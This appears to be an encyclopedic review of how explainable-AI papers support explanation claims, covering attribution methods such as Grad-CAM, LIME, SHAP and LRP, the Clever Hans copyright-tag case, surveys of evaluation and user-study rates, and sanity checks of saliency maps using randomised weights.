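# Reliability of explanation claims in explainable AI research

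## What explanation claims are and how papers support them

Explainable AI (XAI) research develops ways for people to understand how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Researchers publish explanation methods, which are procedures for explaining a model or one of its outputs, and findings that rest on those methods. Both kinds of publication contain explanation claims, which are statements that an explanation correctly describes a model, reveals something about the world, or helps a user. These claims are harder to check than claims about accuracy, which researchers can test by comparing a model's answers with known ones. There is usually no ground truth, or known correct explanation, for why a model gave an answer, so researchers have to argue for their explanations less directly.

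### Trained models and post-hoc explanations

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for the class "horse". The function contains adjustable numbers, often millions, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), for example, studied a neural network that had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million images. No programmer wrote rules for these classes. Anyone with access to the network can read its numbers, but can learn very little from them about why a photograph got a particular label.

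Simpler models are easier to explain. In a linear model, each input has a single weight that applies in every case. In a nonlinear model, the important inputs differ from case to case. For example, a network may recognise one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails or bow (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*). A good test score also doesn't show what a model relies on. A car classifier that uses the highway in the background can do well on test pictures from the same collection and badly on cars photographed anywhere else (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*).

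A post-hoc explanation is one that researchers make after training, for a model that was not designed to be readable. It is often a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a measurement) by its importance to the output. Scores drawn over an image form a heatmap, which many papers call a saliency map. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a dog and a cat. The heatmap for the class "tiger cat" highlights the cat but not the dog, and the heatmap for "boxer" highlights the dog but not the cat.

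For data other than images, the scores usually go into a table or bar chart. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A model outputs a sickness score of 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. To explain the score of 2, one can start from a patient with neither symptom, add the symptoms one at a time, and average each symptom's effect on the score over the two possible orders.

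| Order | Change due to fever | Change due to cough | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever first, then cough | +5 | −3 | 2 |
| Cough first, then fever | −3 | +5 | 2 |
| Average (the feature score) | +1 | +1 | 2 |

Both scores of +1 are correct by their own definition. Curing the cough would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5, but a reader who saw only the bottom row might guess that it would lower the score to 1. Even an exact feature attribution omits information, and a reader has to know how a method defines importance before drawing conclusions from it.

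### How four common methods produce their scores

Gradient heatmaps are the oldest of the four methods described here. Simonyan and colleagues compute the derivative of the network's score for a class with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. The derivative's absolute value is the pixel's importance. A colour pixel has one derivative for each of its three channels, and they use the largest absolute value. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

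Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. The networks it explains contain layers of small grids called feature maps, which respond to visual patterns and record roughly where each one occurs in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues take the last of these layers, compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell, and average the derivatives over each map to get that map's weight. They then add the weighted maps together, set negative totals to zero, and enlarge the result to the size of the photograph. For two of the standard networks of the time, the grid has only 14 by 14 cells, so the highlighted areas are broad patches without fine outlines.

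LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of one input, deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, making copies close to the original count more, and uses the linear model's weights as the scores. The paper applies LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one post, the words behind the prediction included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion.

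SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, extends the sickness table to any number of features. It starts from the model's average output, adds the features of one input one at a time, records how much each addition changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. These averages are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a group's winnings fairly among its players. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, in its apartment-price example, replaces each missing feature with a random value from the dataset. The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so users of SHAP usually approximate the values.

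These methods can disagree even when they all work correctly. Wang and Wang (2022) illustrate this with a linear model in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*. A gradient method returns an input's weight, while a method that divides the output among the inputs returns the weight multiplied by the input's value. An input with a weight of 3 and a value of 0 therefore scores 3 by the first method and 0 by the second. The first score measures how the output would respond if the input changed, and the second measures how much the input contributed to this particular output.

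### Three claims that papers often merge

Lundberg and Lee begin their paper with three benefits of interpreting a model correctly: appropriate trust from users, ideas for improving the model, and understanding of the process being modelled. Each benefit needs its own evidence, since an explanation can provide one without providing another.

A claim that an explanation describes the model is a claim about what the model computes. Researchers can support it by changing the input or the model and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. They can also test the method on a model whose workings they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that they had limited to ten words per review, and it recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers used. This is good evidence for models of that sort, but weaker evidence for large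 neural networks, where a linear approximation may fit poorly.

A claim about the world needs more support than an accurate explanation of the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention research that led to such a claim, in which an accurate classifier of gene sequences helped to show which patterns mark splice sites, the places where a cell cuts and rejoins genetic material. Another textbook chapter, *Shapley Values and Additive Explanations*, describes feature scores as "predictive attributions, not causal effects". A 2026 review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, lists medical-imaging models whose predictions depend on hospital identifiers and scanner properties. A doctor could learn from a perfect explanation of such a model that it relies on the scanner, but would learn nothing about the disease. Evidence for a claim about the world has to come from outside the model, for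 example from a laboratory experiment or new data in which the suspected cause varies independently of other factors.

To show that explanations help users, researchers need a user study that compares how well people do a task with and without them. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, then showed the same predictions with LIME explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study was small, and because every student saw the plain predictions first, some of the change may come from seeing the pictures twice. But the change was large enough that the explanations probably caused most of it.

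### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often conflate when evaluating explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They describe, for example, an add-on program that learns from human-written explanations to write a sentence justifying each of a model's decisions. Its sentences will tend to be plausible, but nothing guarantees that they match how the model reached those decisions.

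The dangerous explanations are those with high plausibility and low faithfulness. An explanation that looks sensible gives people less reason to investigate than one that looks odd, whether or not either is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. If the prediction really depended on something the judge would have rejected, the explanation hides it, and the defendant may lose their liberty because of the error.

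Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in testing its faithfulness, since anyone able to judge would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also distrust users' task performance as a test of faithfulness. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, even though the highlights describe nothing in the model and are therefore entirely unfaithful. They also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is a simplification, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and a single counterexample does not make a method worthless.

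### The usual support in a paper

Papers mostly support explanation claims with some mixture of example figures, benchmark scores, expert agreement, user studies and experiments on the model. Example figures take the least effort to produce. They show what the method produces, but how strongly they support a claim depends on how the researchers picked them. Simonyan and colleagues state that they drew their heatmaps for randomly selected test images, which makes the heatmaps more informative than hand-picked successes would be. Selective reporting, in which researchers publish the examples, settings or metrics that worked without saying how many they tried, is hard to detect from the figures alone.

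Some papers support their claims with benchmark scores, which look more objective. Selvaraju and colleagues turned heatmaps into boxes around objects and compared these with boxes that people had drawn. Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5%, against 61.1% for gradient heatmaps on the same network. The error rate is a fair measure of how well a heatmap locates an object, but it measures faithfulness only if the network used the object itself to recognise it, and whether it did is in doubt.

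Wang and Wang demonstrate the problem with a linear classifier of handwritten digits, whose weights are fully known. They raised the weight of the top left pixel equally for all ten digits, which left the accuracy at 79.51%. The rate at which the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the digit dropped from 100% to 0%, although the explanation was exact in both cases. The example is somewhat artificial, because a pixel that raises every class equally cannot affect which class the classifier picks, but it shows that a test based on human-drawn boxes can reject a correct explanation.

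Expert agreement is the match between an explanation and what specialists mark, expect or approve. It has the same weakness, since specialists know the subject but not the model. The objection is weaker when people know the model. Lundberg and Lee told participants the rule behind a simple model, such as the sickness score, and asked them to divide the credit among the inputs. The answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or an older method, DeepLIFT. This supports SHAP's way of dividing credit, but it cannot show that the approximations needed for a large network are accurate.

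The Grad-CAM paper also reports both user studies and experiments on the model. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers explanations from two networks that had made the same correct predictions, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with a rival method. This result concerns users' impressions. To test faithfulness, they covered patches of 2,510 images, measured how the network's score changed, and compared those changes with the heatmaps. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and between 0.168 and 0.220 for three earlier methods. The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods. The figures support "more faithful than these three" on this test,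 but 0.254 is a low correlation, so calling Grad-CAM "faithful" without qualification would overstate the result.

### A claim that held up: the horse and the copyright tag

Around 1900 a horse called Clever Hans became famous for doing arithmetic, but it turned out that he was watching his trainer's reactions. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar modern case in Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier that summarises small patches of the image and passes the summary to a linear model. On the class "horse", the network had an average precision of 81.6% and the older classifier 80.5%, so nobody could tell from the benchmark results that the two worked differently.

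Lapuschkin and colleagues made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a model's output score backwards through the model and divides it at each step according to what each part contributed. In a horse picture, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted a photographer's copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the image-recognition challenge had overlooked the tags for many years.

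At this stage, the explanation claim was that the classifier recognised these pictures as horses because of the tag. If so, removing the tag should stop the classifier from reporting a horse, and adding it to a picture of something else should make the classifier report one. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested both predictions, either of which could have failed. When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse.

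The evidence is strong because the model stayed fixed and only one detail of the input changed. It also doesn't depend on whether the heatmap looks plausible. A heatmap over the horse's body would have looked better to almost any reader, but it would have been wrong, and a benchmark based on boxes around horses would normally have counted the correct heatmap as a failure. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* supports the same effect with a different kind of evidence.

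In that 2021 paper, 95% of the heatmaps sampled for a horse picture gave the suspect tag a high score. Agreement among heatmaps shows that the finding is stable, but it is weaker evidence than removing the tag and seeing the model's answer change.

Selvaraju and colleagues report a case that falls in between. Their heatmaps suggested that a classifier of doctors and nurses relied on faces and hairstyles, and in the training pictures 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the model, it reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, whereas the original model had scored 82% at test time. The improvement fits the explanation, but it would probably also have occurred if the heatmaps had been wrong, because more balanced training data tends to help regardless of which cue the first model used.

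The horse result does not establish that layer-wise relevance propagation is faithful for every model, and the tag cannot explain how the classifier recognised the four-fifths of horse pictures that lacked one. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a computer to sort the classifier's heatmaps into groups and found that it also relied on horses with riders and the wooden hurdles of show-jumping events. The same sorting revealed a flaw in the neural network that they had missed when inspecting heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye. The network was recognising some aeroplanes by the strips of plain blue sky added to the picture's borders to make it square. They also tested this claim by filling the borders differently, and the network's output changed strongly.

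## Surveys of what explainable AI papers test

Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the copyright tag from a horse picture, a test that their explanation could have failed. Apart from reviews of single fields such as genomics and dental imaging, three recent surveys count how many explainable AI papers report tests, and how many of those tests involve people. Their figures for studies with people range from 0.7% to 22%. Most of that spread probably comes from which papers the surveyors counted and how they looked for the studies.

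### Example figures, metrics and faithfulness tests

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed papers from twelve large computer science conferences held between 2014 and 2020. They searched titles for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", excluded workshop papers and irrelevant results, and kept 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing, 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% reported a user study. Only 23% of the papers with user studies, about 16 of the 312, recruited specialists in the subject.

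The share of papers relying on examples alone fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Roughly half of the papers at the more applied conferences had only examples, compared with 20% to 30% at the more theoretical ones. Some papers without metrics gave mathematical arguments instead, and others presented their models as readable by design, so the lack of metrics was not always careless.

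A paper that uses a metric has not necessarily tested faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness (their word for faithfulness) and coherence (which is close to plausibility). Of the papers with quantitative evaluation, 73 measured only one of the twelve, often coherence, so the share of papers that measured faithfulness must be lower than 58%. A typical coherence score compares a heatmap with boxes that people drew around objects, and Wang and Wang's digit classifier showed that an exact explanation can fail such a test.

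Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed more recent papers using a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instead of human readers. The model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. *Position* gives the period as 2023–2024, but its results also include ICLR 2025. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11% claimed to define explainability or interpretability formally, and 11% claimed to include a user study.

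Moshkovitz and colleagues wrote the questions about what papers claim because they did not trust a language model to judge whether a test was sound. A weak faithfulness test therefore counts as much as a strong one. The answers may also be wrong. The researchers checked 25 of them by hand and agreed with 22, or 88%. With so few checks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. There were 20 questions, so each had about one check on average, which is almost no evidence of how accurate the percentage for any one question is.

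*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports a larger check of a similar procedure, applied to papers about the reasoning that language models write out before answering. The researchers labelled 100 papers by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o's. The labels were within one level of each other on the rating scale for 80% of the papers. Most disagreements arose because GPT-4o labelled papers as making interpretability claims that they did not make, sometimes when the papers contained words such as "explanation" or "monitor". If Gemini made the same kind of mistake, the 56% for faithfulness tests is too high, but the two groups used different models and asked them different questions.

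Papers that only use an explanation method seem to test it less often than papers that introduce one. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed 187 application papers that cited SHAP or LIME, used a post-hoc method and called their model explainable or interpretable. They counted any experiment on the quality of the explanations as an evaluation, including a case study, and found none in 152 papers (81%). Of the papers that relied on existing SHAP or LIME software, 19 of 138 evaluated the explanations, compared with 16 of the 49 that proposed their own method. The review covered only open-access papers, and only one person read the full texts, so the exact rates are less certain than the large gap between the two groups.

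### Why the rates of human studies differ

The lowest figure, 0.7%, comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of published papers and preprints, for titles and abstracts with phrases such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". Of the 18,254 papers they found, they kept the 253 whose title or abstract also had a phrase about testing with people, and three people scored each one. Sixteen were off topic, 109 had no human evaluation of the method, and 128 had one. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254.

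The result depends heavily on the second search, which required "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user" to come just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "feedback", "interview" or a form of "evaluate" or "validate". Because the list does not include "study", an abstract that described a "user study" and used none of the listed phrases would not have matched. The search would also have missed a paper that mentioned its experiment only in the main text. The 0.7% figure counts the other 18,001 papers as having no human study, although Suh and colleagues did not read them.

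Two other counts suggest that the search missed many studies. Nauta and colleagues' 22% amounts to about 69 papers with user studies, from twelve conferences alone. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) classifies 82 studies from a single field. The counts are not directly comparable, because some of these papers may not contain the phrases that Suh and colleagues used to find explainable AI papers. Still, all fields together probably produced more than 128 human studies in a decade.

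The surveys also calculate their percentages from different sets of papers. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced an explanation method, whereas Suh and colleagues' 18,254 papers include any with a search phrase in the title or abstract, except reviews and papers not in English. Suh and colleagues tried to correct for irrelevant papers by assuming they were as common in the full set as among the 253, and the result stayed at about 0.7%. But the 253 all mentioned some kind of testing or feedback, so irrelevant papers may be much more common among the rest.

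| Survey | Papers counted | How the surveyors found human studies | Share with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method, twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | People read the main text | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, main survey | 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2023–2025 | A language model answered a question about each paper | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, extra check | Papers from CVPR and ACL, 2025 | The same | 19% and 20% |
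| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers from Scopus | Phrase search of titles and abstracts, then reading of 253 papers | 0.7% |

The choice of conference explains much of the remaining difference. Nauta and colleagues included CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and ACL, a language-processing conference, and Moshkovitz and colleagues found rates close to 20% at both in 2025. Those rates come from a small extra check of 79 CVPR papers and 108 ACL papers. The first two rows alone are therefore weak evidence that user studies became half as common after 2020. Topics may matter too, since 19% of papers in the main survey were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, and much of that work is for other researchers and has no outside users to recruit. A reasonable estimate is that between a tenth and a fifth of explainable AI papers at leading conferences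 report a user study.

The 0.7% is best read as a minimum, meaning that at least 128 of the 18,254 papers tested a method with people. It does not support the paper's title or its statement that over 99% of explainable AI papers lack a human evaluation, because both depend on papers that nobody on the team read. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the rate only to 7%, but they did not measure the size of the error, and 7% would be close to what Moshkovitz and colleagues found. According to an article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, Suh had expected 30% to 40%, higher than any rate in the table.

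A sounder result from the same work comes from the 237 relevant papers that the team did read. Of these, 46% had no human evaluation, even though their titles or abstracts contained a phrase such as "human feedback" or "user test". Some compared their explanations with labels that people had made earlier, and some used human data only to train the system. These papers did not necessarily claim to have tested anything on people, since "human feedback" can refer to training data. But a reader cannot infer from such phrases in an abstract that a paper includes a user study.

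### The quality of the user studies, and claims that need none

Suh and colleagues found many weaknesses in the 128 papers that did test with people. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many did not describe the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers, who may have recruited people inclined to judge their work favorably. Many used college students to test systems intended for doctors, pilots or cybersecurity experts, and some papers that did use experts had only two or three. Suh and colleagues give counts only for the missing or approximate participant numbers, so it is unclear how common the other problems are.

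Researchers also often asked weak questions. In many papers, they asked participants whether they found the system explainable, yes or no. In others, they asked participants to choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one with grammatical errors or faulty logic. Shymanski, Brue and Sen argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) that most explanations make users more satisfied, whether or not the explanations are correct. If so, a new method that described the model wrongly would still do well in a comparison with no explanation. The husky and wolf experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues partly avoided this problem, because the students had to find a fault that the researchers already knew about.

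A low rate of user studies does not by itself show that research is bad. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, argue that not every explainable AI paper needs one. For example, if a method estimates a defined quantity, researchers can compare its speed and accuracy with those of other methods without asking for anyone's opinion. Suh and colleagues accept that some scientific uses need no broad human evaluation, since experts can check the discovery directly. They suppose that such work is a small minority of the field, but did not count it.

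Whether a paper needs a user study depends on what it claims. None of the three surveys checked whether each paper's tests match its claims, so they can't show how many papers lack the right evidence.

### How users of explanation methods check them

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 people who had used post-hoc explanations in a recent project how they had evaluated the explanations' correctness. Respondents could choose several answers.

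| How respondents checked correctness | People (of 34) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the subject | 13 | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 12 | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 4 | 11.8% |
| Did not check, but assumed correctness because the explanations met their expectations | 5 | 14.7% |
| Did not check, and were unsure | 3 | 8.8% |

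Expert agreement was the most common check, and the last two rows add up to the 23.5% who did not test faithfulness or assumed it. Both practices favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. Nauta and colleagues point out that an odd explanation may come from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method, and looking at the explanation does not reveal which. Respondents could give several answers, so the figures do not show how many relied on expert knowledge alone. Fifteen respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

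These figures are suggestive at best, because with 34 respondents each person accounts for about three percentage points. The respondents also do not represent industry, since 70.6% of them worked in academia. They chose to take part, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been keener to answer. This could help explain why 26 of the 34 reported that the methods had helped moderately or significantly. The survey is also weak evidence for Moshkovitz and colleagues' claim that practitioners ignore existing metrics because the metrics have no proven relevance to their work, since none of the questions they list was about why people had not used a metric.

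### Do publishing incentives favour new methods?

Moshkovitz and colleagues believe that explainable AI has developed in the wrong order, with researchers inventing methods before agreeing on what the methods should achieve or how to test them. They want reviewers to treat a clear problem definition or a good evaluation as a contribution in its own right. They argue that if reviewers reward new methods, researchers who need publications will produce methods and put less work into definitions and tests, which earn them little credit. They also offer authors a checklist.

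Freiesleben and König describe the sort of paper that results, in which researchers note that models are black boxes, present some mathematics, show images that look as one would expect, and report that their new method wins on a benchmark they invented. They write that such benchmarks become "advertisement space rather than an objective standard for comparison". This harsh description is probably fair for some papers, but Freiesleben and König chose not to name examples and did not count any, so it is an informed impression.

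The argument has some theoretical support. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises earlier work on how rewards for measurable tasks draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. It also cites a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which selection for publication spreads weaker research methods even though nobody cheats. The model shows that this can happen, but not that it has happened in explainable AI.

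In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate novelty together with significance. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) compares the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers agreed. High-rated papers were accepted and low-rated papers rejected in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97.0% for empirical novelty. The link looks this strong partly because the sample leaves out papers with middling ratings, and because good papers tend to be novel as well. A new definition or test can also make a paper novel, even if it proposes no method. Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, analysed more than 28,000 ICLR submissions and found that other factors, such as clear writing and active replies to reviewers, were also associated with acceptance. Neither analysis was specific to explainable AI.

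Moshkovitz and colleagues found that about 77% of accepted papers, subject to the language model's errors, propose new methods. They did not look at rejected papers, so this figure cannot show what reviewers prefer. If 77% of rejected papers also proposed new methods, reviewers would have shown no preference for them. The survey also gives no figure for other areas of machine learning, where new methods may be just as common. It therefore remains a conjecture that publishing incentives caused the shortage of definitions and tests.

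The evidence of a shortage is stronger for definitions than for applications. Srinivas (2026) traces the position paper *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* to a 2023 workshop that received few papers on applications, although the organisers had asked for them. The paper says that very few of the surveyed papers "think about applications, evaluations or definitions". The survey supports this for definitions, since 11% of the papers gave formal ones. But 76% claimed to demonstrate a concrete downstream effect, such as finding a fault in a model or improving its performance, and 56% claimed a faithfulness test. Srinivas may mean adoption in real work, which is more than an effect in a paper's own experiments, but the survey did not measure adoption.

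Moshkovitz and colleagues answer several objections to their proposal, including that the field is too young for foundations. On this view, many existing methods may be broken, so replacing them could be wiser than building theory around them. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and evaluations that would also apply to future methods, not theorems about current ones. This mostly answers the objection, since researchers need some test to know which methods to replace.

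Another objection is that quick empirical work helps people now, while foundations may take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that sound principles could bring larger and more lasting gains, but they give no evidence for this prediction. Their own survey partly supports the objection, because most respondents had found current methods helpful, although people can find an explanation helpful even when it is wrong. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not ask researchers to stop developing methods, and they exempt from their criticism work on model internals that mainly aims at scientific understanding. Some of the 617 papers probably fall under that exemption, in which case the 77% includes methods they do not mean to criticise.

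The most serious objection is that explainable AI might develop as deep learning did, where useful methods came first and the theory is still incomplete. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could clearly see progress as accuracy improved on shared benchmarks, and that explainable AI has no comparable measure. This answer is convincing for explanations of large networks, but less so for models whose workings researchers know in advance, such as the ten-word review classifiers of Ribeiro and colleagues. With those models, researchers can see whether a new method succeeds before anyone has agreed on a general definition of an explanation.

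## Heatmaps tested on networks with scrambled weights

Even without a ground truth for a large image network, researchers can check whether a heatmap depends on the network. They replace the trained weights with random numbers, which wipes out what the network learned, and make the heatmap again. If the heatmap looks the same, it gives no evidence of what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) ran this kind of test on several popular methods and found that some of the clearest-looking heatmaps barely changed.

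### Judging heatmaps by their looks

According to Adebayo and colleagues, visual appeal often guided the researchers who proposed early heatmap methods. Plain gradient heatmaps are speckled and hard to read. Guided Backpropagation computes heatmaps in almost the same way, but it sets negative values to zero while working back through the network, which makes the heatmaps look like clean drawings of the object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that these heatmaps are more appealing than plain gradients but not better in any clear sense.

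The label beside a heatmap also affects how convincing the heatmap looks. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, complains that researchers tend to show heatmaps only for the correct label. Her example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heatmaps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", which look essentially the same. A reader who saw only the first would probably conclude that the network had recognised the dog. She adds that heatmaps tend to highlight edges, so they could look alike for every label even if the model were always wrong.

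Rudin illustrates the problem with one picture but doesn't count how often it occurs. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) measured it on 200 photographs in *When Explanations Lie*. They compared each heatmap for the correct label with one for a randomly chosen label, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Many methods that alter the backward pass, as Guided Backpropagation does, scored very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Rudin's complaint is therefore serious for some methods and much less so for others. The Grad-CAM paper comes closer to the demonstration she wants by showing different heatmaps for a dog and a cat in the same picture, although both labels were correct.

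### Random weights and shuffled labels

In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights one layer at a time, working from the output back to the input. After each step they made a new heatmap and compared it with the original. They also randomised a single layer while leaving the others intact. For photographs they used Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection, and randomised it in 17 steps. They repeated the test on two smaller kinds of network, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

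For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing pictures and trained new networks on them. A network can only learn shuffled labels by memorising them. These networks matched more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels, using the same test pictures. For example, if a heatmap stayed the same when a network was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

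They measured similarity in four ways: rank correlation between the pixel scores with their signs, rank correlation without the signs, SSIM, and a comparison of the edge directions in the two maps. As a check, they compared the gradient heatmaps of 50 photographs against random noise, and all four measures were close to zero.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
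| Gradient | How fast the class score changes with the pixel | Changed | Changed substantially |
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over noisy copies of the picture | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the last layer's feature maps | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs changed, outline stayed | Signs changed, outline stayed |
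| Integrated Gradients | Like gradient × input, with the gradient averaged as the picture fades in from a blank one | Signs changed, outline stayed | Signs changed, outline stayed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient without the negative values | Barely changed | Changed, but still highlighted most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also barely changed when the weights were random. This sharper version of Grad-CAM had done well with online workers in the Grad-CAM paper's user study. For a network that estimates children's ages from skeletal X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a network with completely random weights.

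A bug in the original code caused part of this result. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that it kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were random. The X-ray example used a fully random network, so the bug may have affected it too. With their own code, Sixt and colleagues still found that Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same when the last layer was random. They found similar behaviour in several other methods, including common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse and copyright-tag result.

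Whether a method seemed to pass also depended on the similarity measure. The outline of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients maps through several steps of randomisation, yet the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Displaying only the size of each score, without its sign, hides this change. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but by SSIM its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation. They set no threshold for how much the maps must change for a method to pass, which leaves room for judgement in borderline cases.

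### The edge detector, and why edges survive

Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture. An edge detector uses no training data and no model, so it cannot explain a classifier. Its output still looked strikingly similar to some heatmaps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. A heatmap that outlines a bird may therefore contain little more than the picture itself, and a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird can easily take the outline as confirmation. The resemblance alone doesn't prove a heatmap wrong, since a network may rely on edges. The case against Guided Backpropagation is strong because its maps both resemble edges and respond weakly to changes in the network.

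*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) explains how a method can redraw the input picture even when the network's weights are random. A hidden unit in these networks multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up, and outputs zero if the total is negative. The units that respond to a picture are therefore those whose weights resemble it at least slightly, even if the weights are random. A plain gradient adds some of these weight patterns and subtracts others, so the resemblance tends to cancel out. Guided Backpropagation omits the subtractions, so it produces a sum of patterns that all resemble the picture a little.

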